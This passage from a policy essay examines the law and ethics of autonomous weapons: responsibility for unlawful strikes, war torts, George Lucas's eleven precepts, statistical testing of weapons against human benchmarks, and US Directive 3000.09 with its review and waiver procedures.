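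The protocol's wording fits both readings. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. This duty favours the stricter reading, although armies lawfully fire missiles that they can't recall. The permissive reading works well when the limits are so cautious that hardly any reasonable commander would find the result excessive, as is the case over the exclusion zone. A fixed limit beside the flats would either forbid almost every strike or allow some in circumstances that nobody had considered. The law therefore seems to require a human evaluation, but in easy cases people can make it before launch and for several possible targets at once.

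### Who answers for an unlawful strike

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines a torpedo-armed weapon that patrols a preset area of sea and attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, and everyone aboard dies.

The *state* that used the weapon is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody intended the result, and it owes reparation if the attack broke the law. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) consider state responsibility for developing weapons as well as using them. A state that skipped a required weapons review could be at fault before anyone launched the weapon. But if the crew took all feasible precautions and the weapon made an unforeseeable mistake, there may have been no breach. Even if there was a breach, the families would normally depend on their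 own government to pursue the claim.

A *criminal* case against an individual is harder. War crimes require someone to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. If an officer knew that the weapon confused cruise ships with warships and sent it into a busy shipping lane, a prosecutor could argue that this was reckless. If nobody knew, there is no crime, and Crootof thinks nobody should be convicted. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when the machine's behaviour results from learning, misread sensor data or a malfunction.

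*Command responsibility* covers superiors who fail to control their troops. The modern doctrine dates from the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose soldiers had committed atrocities in the Philippines. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. So an admiral may be liable if he ignores reports that one of his captains recklessly sends autonomous weapons into shipping lanes. But if the weapon alone went wrong, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the admiral isn't liable under this doctrine even if he was careless.

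Some lawyers think existing law can handle such cases. MacIntosh cites Jens David Ohlin, who compares the users of autonomous weapons to masterminds who commit crimes through other people or through instruments. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, will always leave accountability gaps. Ohlin's comparison works for an officer who wanted the cruise ship sunk, but it is less helpful if no one involved wanted that.

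Crootof's solution, proposed in 2016, is to make a state liable for a "war tort" when one of its autonomous weapons seriously violates humanitarian law, even if no person acted wilfully. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if nobody committed a crime. Tort law grew during the Industrial Revolution, when useful but dangerous machines injured many people by accident, and Crootof sees autonomous weapons as a similar problem.

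A later article by Crootof (2022), also called *War Torts*, extends the idea to *lawful* attacks that harm civilians, whatever the weapon. If the bomb kills two people in the flats and the attack was proportionate, nobody currently owes their families anything. Under the later proposal, the state would have to pay the families, which would give it a financial reason to look for a safer way to destroy the radar.

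Powerful states seem to have little reason to agree to war torts. Crootof herself cites a 2008 finding that governments had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, few of which had entered into force. A rich country might also treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Even so, the families would be better off than they are now, when an attacker owes them nothing for a lawful killing. War torts would not satisfy Sparrow, however, because he wants a person who can fairly take the blame, and under war torts the state would pay instead.

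### Legal but wrong

The deaths in the flats show one limit of equating ethics with law, because many people would think the attackers owe the families something even if the strike was lawful. The law also generally permits an army to kill conscripts in their sleep, even if they never wanted to fight and could do no harm that night. And it applies equally to both sides, so an army that invades a neighbouring country can obey humanitarian law in every attack, though few of us would call its conduct ethical.

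There are good reasons for the law to be this lenient. If it allowed only the side with a just cause to fight, both sides would claim a just cause, and neither would have much reason to spare prisoners. These are reasons not to punish certain acts, but they don't show that the acts are right.

Soldiers can respond to the difference between law and ethics by holding fire when the law would let them shoot. Sometimes they may even have to disobey the law. MacIntosh, despite his enthusiasm for automation, writes that "knowing what law is means in part knowing that sometimes you should break it". A machine that only complied with the law could not make either choice.

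The other limit is that people can't always find out what is legal without making a moral judgement. They have to make one to decide whether 2.1 expected deaths are "excessive", or whether a precaution is "feasible". A pilot who flies low might get a better look at the flats before dropping the bomb, but the enemy would be more likely to shoot the aircraft down, so someone has to judge how much danger the pilot must accept for the sake of the residents. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in view of all the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". The commander must weigh the two under this definition, but it doesn't specify how much weight each deserves.

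Somebody, perhaps an engineer who chose a threshold, may already have made an ethical judgement on the army's behalf when the minister says that the gun is lawful and therefore needs no ethical defence. Deleting the words "ethical considerations" from the UN text did not remove such judgements from the law. Rules differ in how much judgement they require. The ban on deliberately shooting civilians requires little, and a weapon that cannot recognise civilians would be unacceptable in a crowded street on any moral view.

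### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty can point out that existing rules cover every weapon, including future ones. These rules forbid the launch over the town, for example. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also review the weapon before they use it. A special treaty would have to define its subject, and engineers would soon build something just outside the definition. The treaty might also prohibit a weapon that kills fewer civilians than the alternative. Kevin Jon Heller argues, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do. McFarland's approach allows for this, since it requires close human involvement in some attacks and permits reliance on the machine in others. A government that ignores existing rules is also unlikely to obey new ones, so diplomats might achieve more by enforcing the law they have.

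Supporters of new rules reply that general rules don't help much when governments read them differently. In a 2023 appeal, reported in The Citizen's *UN, Red Cross want bans, curbs on killer robots*, the UN and the ICRC warned that countries could hold "different views" on how the law applies to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) gives examples of states making general principles more specific. Aerial bombing did not exist when governments agreed on the Hague rules of 1907, and Additional Protocol I later spelled out what distinction requires. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that explode when a person comes near but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control, which shows that a treaty can distinguish between weapons by whether a human controls them. Human Rights Watch also expects a clear ban to be easier to monitor and to create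 a stigma that influences states outside the treaty. The ICRC (2026) warns that the risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed these weapons widely.

Both sides could be right about the law, because they partly want different things from it. Someone who only wants attacks to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions needs new rules if the old ones are too unclear to guide commanders. Someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill needs a new rule in any case, since existing law does not prohibit this. People who fear that two navies' software will start a war by accident also need one, because humanitarian law governs attacks and has no rule against weapons that make wars more likely. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) defends a binding duty of human control partly because of such strategic risks.

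New rules would settle some disputes better than others. A treaty that capped flight time at one hour would prohibit a munition that circles for twelve hours over a coast with fishing harbours, so nobody would have to argue about whether its crew could foresee the effects. But no treaty could specify in advance how many residents a commander may put at risk to destroy a radar.

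## Lucas's proposal to replace moral argument with precepts

In 2013 George Lucas thought people should stop waiting for a treaty and stop arguing about whether autonomous weapons are ethical. He wanted those who build and use the weapons to write down the standards they already share and follow them, and he offered eleven precepts as a first draft.

### Safe, reliable and lawful

Lucas argued that an army needs a gun that does what its programmers intended, without accidents, and whose programming conforms to the law of war and the rules of engagement. He found researchers' attempts to model moral reasoning in software fascinating but highly speculative. He also thought them unnecessary, because nobody needs a gun with a conscience. In a talk summarised in the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, he answered the title question with "no". He preferred to ask whether engineers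 could design a robot that complies with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and answered that with "maybe".

Lucas therefore argues that engineers should turn the main ethical concerns into specifications and, if they can't meet them, "desist until they succeed". This condition makes the proposal stricter than it may sound. If the specification for a sentry gun includes recognising people who surrender, and nobody can build a gun that does so reliably, nobody should use sentry guns.

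In *Automated warfare*, Lucas gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle tracking a foreign submarine, which flees into a marine sanctuary administered by a third country. A human captain would have standing orders to ask headquarters for clearance or break off the chase. Programmers can give the vehicle the same instruction, which it will follow without understanding why anyone should respect the sanctuary.

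The example works because somebody has marked the sanctuary on a chart and the vehicle has time to request instructions. Lucas calls such missions "highly scripted". No chart shows where civilian harm becomes excessive, and in this example the programmers have left the difficult decision to people at headquarters.

### Soft law

Lucas took his method from *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), an article he wrote with Marchant, Allenby, Ronald Arkin and seven others. The article recommends considering *soft law*, meaning agreed standards that are not legally binding.

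Codes of conduct are the simplest form of informal coordination. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and discussed safety rules for genetic engineering, which researchers around the world came to follow. Governments can coordinate informally too. In the Australia Group, officials from forty-one countries agree on which materials to control to prevent their use in chemical or biological weapons, and each country then applies its own export rules. For military robots, Marchant and colleagues suggest that countries could share technical information or declare a limited moratorium. They could also sign a framework convention with little content at first and add stricter protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

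Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, and engineers can help draft it. But nobody has to obey it, and competing codes have no order of priority. In synthetic biology, for example, three groups proposed different codes to manage the security risks. Marchant and colleagues conclude that a code probably won't be enough to ensure that armies use lethal robots ethically, though it could be the starting point for a treaty.

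Lucas is less cautious about soft law and more hostile to treaties. He calls proposals for a ban premature and ill informed. He argues that governments with little regard for international law would ignore a ban, which would undermine respect for law in general. He also fears that a ban would hold back robots for disaster relief. His worry about enforcement applies at least as much to voluntary precepts, since a government that breaks a treaty it has signed is unlikely to follow a code. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, thinks that negotiating a treaty would strengthen the norm against autonomous weapons even if the norm already had wide support.

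Lucas doesn't claim to be making law. He wants people to ask whether he has stated each precept correctly, how many of them accept it, and what he has left out.

### When a mission is permissible

The first four precepts concern the mission and the choice of weapon. Under *mission legality*, a mission that is lawful and "morally justifiable on all other relevant grounds" does not become wrong merely because software replaces the pilot. Lucas makes exceptions for weapons that treaties already prohibit, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and means that are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves.

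The Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach wanted to put autonomous weapons in that last category. *Terminating the Terminator* (Wallach 2013) gives two reasons, which ICRAC's *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons* reproduces: machines lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Wallach also wanted the US president to declare in an executive order that such weapons violate existing humanitarian law. As The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (2016) explains, this would not require a new rule. It would be much faster than reaching consensus in Geneva, but one president's reading of the law would not bind other countries.

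Lucas replies that autonomous weapons are not obviously comparable to rape or biological weapons, and that Wallach relies on a "largely discredited" objection about accountability. Yet Lucas agrees that nobody can hold a machine accountable, so he must mean that this doesn't matter as long as people can answer for what the machine does. That is one side of the philosophical dispute about responsibility gaps. Lucas also doesn't address Wallach's point about empathy and judgement. He accepts that his first precept would be moot for these weapons if Wallach were right, and no test of a weapon can show whether it is evil in itself.

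The precept on *unnecessary risk* requires armies to spare their own forces every risk they can. Lucas takes it from Strawser but omits Strawser's condition that other things be equal. On its own, the precept would favour a sentry gun that fires early at anyone who approaches, since that keeps the soldiers behind it safest. Other precepts limit this, but Lucas doesn't explain how much extra danger soldiers must accept to make the shepherds safer.

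Under the *moral asymmetry of adversaries*, an army owes its opponents no such protection and no equality of weapons. Lucas's examples are the Taliban, al-Qaeda and drug cartels, whose activities he describes as presumably illegal and unjustifiable. In a footnote he adds that he objects only to the idea that war should be fair, like a joust, and does not reject the doctrine that soldiers on both sides are moral equals.

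The footnote is easier to defend than the precept. Few people think a navy should forgo radar because its enemy has none. But the precept applies only if one's own side is in the right, and in most wars both governments assume they are. A conscript army defending its country also has little in common with a drug cartel. Rival governments could accept the point about jousting, but each would think the rest of the precept described the other.

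The fourth precept, *greatest proportional compliance*, requires forces to use whichever available means is expected to result in the closest compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

### The Arkin test and human oversight

The fifth precept, the modified Arkin test, allows an army to use a machine alongside soldiers or instead of them if someone can show that the machine complies with the relevant laws and rules at least as reliably as humans in similar circumstances. Lucas admits that calling this a test of robot morality is misleading, because it measures compliance with the law. He compares it to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's.

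If the machine is expected both to comply better with the law and to reduce the risk to one's own people, Lucas considers its use "morally required". In the earlier example, the sentry gun shoots two civilians in ten thousand encounters while human guards shoot five, and it keeps the guards out of danger. If those figures reflect how well each complies with the law overall, the army would have a duty to install the gun.

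The test is too lenient if the human standard is poor. Suppose the guards at a badly run post often shoot people who are surrendering. A gun that did so equally often would pass the test, but its attacks would still be illegal even if the usual soldiers would have committed the same violation.

A book chapter described by the Asser Institute warns that asking whether *weapons* comply with humanitarian law, when the law addresses the armed forces that use them, risks blurring existing rules. Lucas could answer this objection by asking whether the army complies at least as well when it uses the gun as when it posts guards. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, raises doubts that are harder to answer about using compliance with the law of war to decide whether deploying a weapon is morally permissible. According to Lucas's precept, a machine that passes the test satisfies the requirements of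 international law "and morality", but the claim about morality needs a moral argument, which the test results don't supply.

The sixth precept, *nondelegation*, forbids armies to delegate a decision to attack with lethal force "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". The people involved also remain accountable. Lucas credits the idea to Peter Asaro, a leading opponent of autonomous weapons.

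This restates the requirement of human control in different words, and Lucas does not define "oversight". It might require an officer to approve each shot, or only to watch the gun and be able to stop it. The crew who launch the radar-hunting munition may have exercised oversight by choosing the search box, since they have not left the decision "solely" to the machine. According to the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, its researcher Jovana Davidovic similarly complains that most policy proposals for AI in war rely on vague calls for control or judgement.

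Nondelegation can also conflict with the Arkin test. Suppose the gun shoots two civilians in ten thousand encounters when left alone, but three when an officer supervises it, because a frightened officer occasionally overrides the gun and fires. The fourth and fifth precepts then favour leaving the gun alone, but the sixth forbids it. Anyone who wants to keep the officer must explain why human involvement justifies an additional death. Asaro's answer is based on what we owe people before we kill them, but this is the sort of moral argument that Lucas hoped to replace.

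### Care, liability and crime

The next three precepts apply to the people who make the weapons. *Due care* requires research, design and manufacturing to comply with precepts one to five, which leaves out nondelegation. The omission may be a slip, because Lucas's next sentence refers to "the above precepts", which would include it. Read literally, the precept would allow a company to build a gun that nobody can supervise and leave oversight to the army. That would be a bad division of labour, because soldiers can't add a missing radio link or stop button on the battlefield.

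Lucas proposes that if developers comply with the precepts in good faith and test rigorously, others should regard their work as legally permissible and morally justifiable. But a voluntary code can't make anything legal, and careful engineering won't persuade someone who thinks machines should never choose whom to kill.

When mistakes still happen, the precept of *product liability* says that victims or their families should receive full and fair compensation. As with Crootof's war torts, they would not have to prove a crime, but under product liability the manufacturer usually pays instead of the state. This gives the company a good reason to fix software that mistakes a walking stick for a rifle. However, the precept depends on "applicable" law, and a shepherd's family may find that no court will hear their claim against a foreign arms manufacturer.

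*Criminal negligence* covers developers who disregard the precepts deliberately or through culpable ignorance, for example by skipping or falsifying tests. Lucas wants courts to treat this as a war crime, reckless endangerment or criminal negligence, and he accepts the death penalty in countries that have it. This precept might well cover the engineer who left the problem with walking sticks out of her report, but prosecutors would need a law that makes her conduct a crime. Lucas thinks existing law already covers reckless design and manufacture. If he is right, criminal liability would come mostly from that law, and the precept would mainly be a way to warn engineers about it.

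### Benchmarks and training

The tenth precept requires someone to measure human performance in the expected conditions before testing the machine, which must then match or exceed that performance. If the benchmark were set afterwards, a manufacturer could choose one its product already meets.

The last precept requires everyone who works on or uses unmanned military systems to attend a seminar of at least eight hours and then sign a copy of the precepts before continuing. Anyone who refuses would be liable for accidents in any phase of their work, which seems harsh on a careful engineer who missed the seminar. Procurement officials must also attend, and they must write the benchmarks into contracts.

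That last requirement may be the most useful part of the scheme. The Asilomar rules became more binding in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health adopted guidelines for the researchers it funded. A defence ministry could do the same without a treaty by refusing to pay for a gun that fails to meet its benchmark.

### How many trials are enough?

Lucas doesn't specify how many tests a weapon needs. Suppose an army tests the sentry gun with actors playing shepherds, and it never fires at one. The gun could still make mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual 95% standard, the army can rule out any error rate that would make a record with no errors less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05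 is close to −3.

| Error rate the army wants to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.05%, the rate of the human guards | About 6,000 | About 9,500 |

The army has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps testing until the figures look good, a bad gun will pass too often.

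A gun that is clearly better than the guards may still fail this test. If it shoots an average of two civilians in ten thousand encounters, it has only about a 30% chance of getting through 6,000 trials without an error. A longer test that allowed a few errors would be less likely to reject such a gun. These figures also treat the guards' error rate as known. The earlier estimate of about 60,000 encounters each for the gun and the guards was much higher mainly because it allowed for uncertainty about both rates and required a good chance of detecting the difference.

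All this assumes that the trials resemble conditions at the border post. Suppose the gun makes no mistakes in dry weather but shoots 2% of the shepherds it meets in heavy rain, when it confuses their sticks with rifles. If one encounter in twenty happens in heavy rain, its overall error rate is 0.1%, twice that of the guards. It would pass 6,000 trials in dry weather without a mistake, and 60,000 more would not reveal the problem.

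The precept requires testing under the conditions of anticipated use, so careful testers would include rain, but they can't include conditions that nobody anticipates. Actors in a trial follow a script, whereas the enemy will look for whatever confuses the gun and use it. The trials also may not be independent, since a thousand runs with the same ten actors on the same hillside provide much less information than a thousand different encounters.

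Compliance with some legal duties cannot be measured as an error rate. Testers can count how often a gun fires at an actor with his hands up because everyone agrees that this is a mistake. But to test whether a machine judges proportionality as well as a commander does, they would first have to agree on which attacks were excessive.

### When the less destructive weapon becomes obligatory

Lucas thinks many of the precepts also apply to cyber operations. If a country may use force at all, it may use a cyber weapon. If it can choose between a cyberattack and a bomb, greatest proportional compliance requires it to use the more discriminate and less destructive weapon, which Lucas says will "presumably" be the cyber weapon. He applies the same reasoning to nonlethal weapons that achieve an equivalent effect.

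Under Lucas's rule, a navy that could disable an enemy warship's radar with software would have to do so rather than launch the radar-hunting munition, provided the effect was the same. The rule is attractive because the sailors would live. But the more discriminate weapon is not always the less destructive one. Software that switches off the radar without hurting anyone may also spread to a hospital, while the munition over an empty sea hits only the warship. It may also be hard to know beforehand whether the two effects would be equivalent. Stuxnet fits Lucas's rule reasonably well, but NotPetya shows why the choice of weapon should not rest on "presumably".

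The duty also probably doesn't follow from the law of war, because the proportionality rule doesn't protect enemy sailors. If both attacks would spare civilians equally, the cyberattack is kinder but not more lawful. Lucas describes proportionality as "economy of force", which makes it sound like a duty to use no more force than necessary against anyone. Many people would welcome such a duty, but it depends on a moral judgement that enemy lives deserve more protection than the law requires.

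### What Lucas can say in reply

Lucas could answer that he never wanted to abolish morality. He writes that law and morality are not irrelevant, and he wants specifications that incorporate the main ethical concerns. On this reading, people settle the moral questions first and engineers then build to the answers, as civil engineers follow a safety code without debating the value of life for each bridge. This is sensible where people have settled those questions. But a specification can't be more widely acceptable than the moral judgements behind it, and opponents of autonomous weapons reject some of those judgements.

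Lucas claims that the precepts reflect an emerging consensus, and that proposals for a ban don't represent most of the people concerned. That was hard to show in 2013, when Wallach and the members of ICRAC disagreed with him. The claim looks weaker now that 98 states want binding rules, although many of them might also accept precepts on testing and negligence.

Lucas's method still has an advantage over vague moral talk. Because he wrote down both the Arkin test and nondelegation, the conflict between them is easy to find, and people can now argue about whether a supervising officer should be able to override a gun that performs better alone. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* is more modest. It gives guidance on developing and using the weapons but takes no position on whether doing so is acceptable.

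Lucas continued to defend soft law. The University of Bath's *Ethics for Military Engineering* (2019) announced a lecture in which he would argue that codes of conduct offered a far better prospect than continued attempts to reform international law, since the CCW talks had produced no substantive agreement. He has been right so far that a treaty is hard to get, and the text of September 2026 is non-binding. But delegates disputed its wording for years, so governments evidently still argue about control even when a text is voluntary.

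The precepts do not address the fear that autonomous weapons will make wars more likely, which is a large omission. In *From Future War to Future Peace*, Lucas (2022) replies to this fear that wars have political and economic causes, and that he knows of no war fought because somebody had invented drones or precision-guided bombs. But a technology can make war more likely without being its main cause.

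In the same essay, Lucas accepts that AI and automation increasingly create a risk of accidents and political misperception. The Arkin test could miss this risk because it assesses one machine at a time. Lucas now recommends testing and evaluating AI-enhanced weapons throughout their lives, with clear responsibility for finding and correcting their weaknesses. This is better than a single benchmark before use, especially for software that changes, but the tests would also have to include rival systems reacting to each other.

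In his 2023 book, Lucas also examines how professions such as engineering could improve the voluntary limits in their own codes. He describes their norms as imposing *moral* obligations, whereas ten years earlier he was impatient with the language of ethics. The theologian Esther Reed and Wallach both endorsed the book. Reed lists "meaningful human control" among its eleven principles, while the 2013 precepts had only "human oversight". An engineer building to that principle would still need to know whether it requires a stop button, a limit on flight time or an officer's approval of every shot.

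## Standards for design and conduct in practice

On 21 November 2012, shortly before Lucas published his precepts, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that set standards for autonomous weapons. Alliances, groups of governments, engineers and software companies have written standards too.

### The American directive

The central rule of the Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. In the American interpretation, an officer who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon may exercise enough judgement even without being able to steer it.

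The directive is more specific about testing. Developers have to show with "sufficient confidence" that a weapon:

- works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts;
- finishes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator for further input;
- is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

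Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off.

The directive requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain, in proportion to the harm a mistake could do. The UN text lost a similar clause, and Human Rights Watch blames the United States, among others, for changes to that text. If that is right, the United States may not have wanted other governments to hold it to such a requirement. It can hardly have thought that no army could meet it, since its own directive includes one.

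The glossary also requires a moral judgement, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, which is sensible because a weapon that never fires is useless. But the directive gives no figure for acceptable levels, and instead makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testing might show that a sentry gun shoots two shepherds in ten thousand encounters, but somebody in that office would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

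### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

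Some weapons skip this review. The table applies the rules to earlier examples.

| Weapon | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship, with a supervisor | Exempt, because it defends people aboard against incoming objects |
| Missile that locks on after launch to a tank in a formation an officer chose | Exempt as "semi-autonomous", if tactics make it likely that the missile finds only that formation |
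| Munition that hunts any enemy radar in an area of sea | Senior review, because a type of target is not a "specific target group" |
| Sentry gun that shoots people, with a supervisor | Senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only objects |
| Program that strikes back at hackers | Outside the directive, which excludes cyberspace capabilities |

The fourth row reflects a moral choice. The drafters evidently thought that a machine that selects people needs more scrutiny than one that selects missiles. The ICRC would ban the sentry gun, but the directive bans no type of weapon and only makes approval harder.

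The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A law summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the department to tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver within 30 days and to give the reasons and expected duration. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review.

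The review still provides a check that years of moral argument did not. Anyone in the American armed forces who wants to develop and use the radar-hunting munition has to persuade senior officials twice, and Congress can later ask those officials why they approved it. However, the officials all work for the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever rejected one.

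### Pressure for speed

The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons changed little of substance. Michael Horowitz, who had moved from academic research to the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense beforehand that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise officials, but it imposed no major new limits, according to another Breaking Defense article.

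Larger changes to the directive may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. No new version seems to have become public by mid-November, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read strictly, this requires more than the directive does, although "as needed" leaves a loophole. An AI-guided munition that nobody can monitor or recall might satisfy the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still not be controllable in this sense.

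A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In the new text, the Pentagon envisions systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The text also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible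 with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine refers to possible future systems.

In September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, apparently the department's own announcement, says the policy does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected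 version followed in November.

There are good reasons to hurry when drones are attacking a base. But if reviewers must sign an explanation to refuse approval, and delay counts as a risk, those with doubts have an incentive to approve. The moral judgement is whether approving a bad weapon is a worse mistake than delaying a good one.

A standard may have little effect even if nobody has relaxed it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office asked ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool, about six Pentagon guidelines from 2021. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether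 anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Ten officials is a small sample for more than 300 AI projects. Some projects were at an early stage, and the figures do not show how many were autonomous weapons. The consequences for falling short were mild. The auditors recommended clearer responsibilities and more staff. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines were only a memo.

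### Testing for control in a weapons review

Many states already have to review new weapons for legality, and these reviews could also test for human control. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes questions for this purpose. Reviewers would ask roughly the following:

1. What matches the weapon's target profile, including civilian objects and people, and how reliably does matching work in different surroundings?
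2. Can the users limit the area and time enough for a commander to judge what the weapon will do there?
3. What does the weapon report back, and can the commander change its settings or switch it off after launch?
4. Who is accountable for its technical performance, in addition to the commander who uses it?

To answer the first question for the radar-hunting munition, engineers would test it against the radars of coastguards and fishing fleets. The second question concerns the search box and the half-hour limit. The munition does badly on the third because nobody can recall it. Article 36 notes that the answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area or a shorter flight.

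Reviewers can measure a weapon's error rate and check whether its stop button works, but not whether human control is sufficient. The NGO Article 36 says its own framework draws no clear line between enough control and too little. Two careful governments could get the same test results for a munition and still disagree about whether it needs a recall function.

Reviews compare a weapon with existing law, so if that law contains no separate duty of human control, a munition could fail the third question and still pass. Article 36 therefore wants a treaty that creates the duty, with the reviews as a way to enforce it. Even without a treaty, answering the questions would be better than arguing about the word "meaningful", because a government would have to write down its answers before using the weapon.

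Reviewers also have to decide what to review. If an army connects a piloted drone to a separate program that gives it targets, each part may have passed its own review, but together they form a new weapon. Article 36 calls for a new review in such cases. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued in 2026 that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would make it harder to leave such software unreviewed on the grounds that it doesn't carry the explosive.

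### When the weapon changes after the review

A supplier may update a weapon's software every month, whereas a shell changes little between testing and use. The directive requires developers to retest changed software to check that its critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the senior officials approved.

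Somebody has to judge whether a change is substantial before running the tests that would reveal its effects. The number of lines of code changed is a poor guide. Rewriting all the display code may not affect a sentry gun's targeting, but changing the confidence threshold for firing could double its mistakes.

Full retesting would be expensive. In the earlier example, an army needed about 6,000 error-free trials to show that the gun was better than the guards. Repeating them for twelve updates a year would take 72,000 trials. The army could run many of them in simulation, but the results would depend on how well the simulation represented real shepherds.

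Rerunning only the scenes in which the old version failed takes less work, but it misses new mistakes in other scenes. Suppose the old version made 100 known mistakes, and an update corrects 90 of them but causes 20 new ones in scenes nobody saved. The retest would find 10 mistakes when there are 30. The update would still be an improvement, but the army would not know about the 20 new mistakes, which might all affect people on crutches.

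If the guns keep learning in the field, fifty guns at fifty border posts may soon all be running different versions of the software. Article 36 warned that machine learning might produce "unstable or uncertain analytical processes". Reviewers could approve limits on what the guns may learn, but they would need evidence that the limits hold. If learning were switched off, the army could instead collect the data centrally and test one new version for all fifty.

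The directive also requires proof that people can reprogram a weapon quickly if it goes wrong. This is useful if a gun starts shooting at walking sticks, but a quick fix leaves little time for testing. It is usually safest to take the gun out of use until the fix has been tested, though an army under attack may refuse to do so.

### Declarations, alliances and safety engineering

The United States has also promoted standards for other countries through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding document it launched in February 2023. The declaration covers training against automation bias, legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

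Governments have also held summits on responsible military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text that affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and recommends risk assessments and testing. The United States and China did not endorse it.

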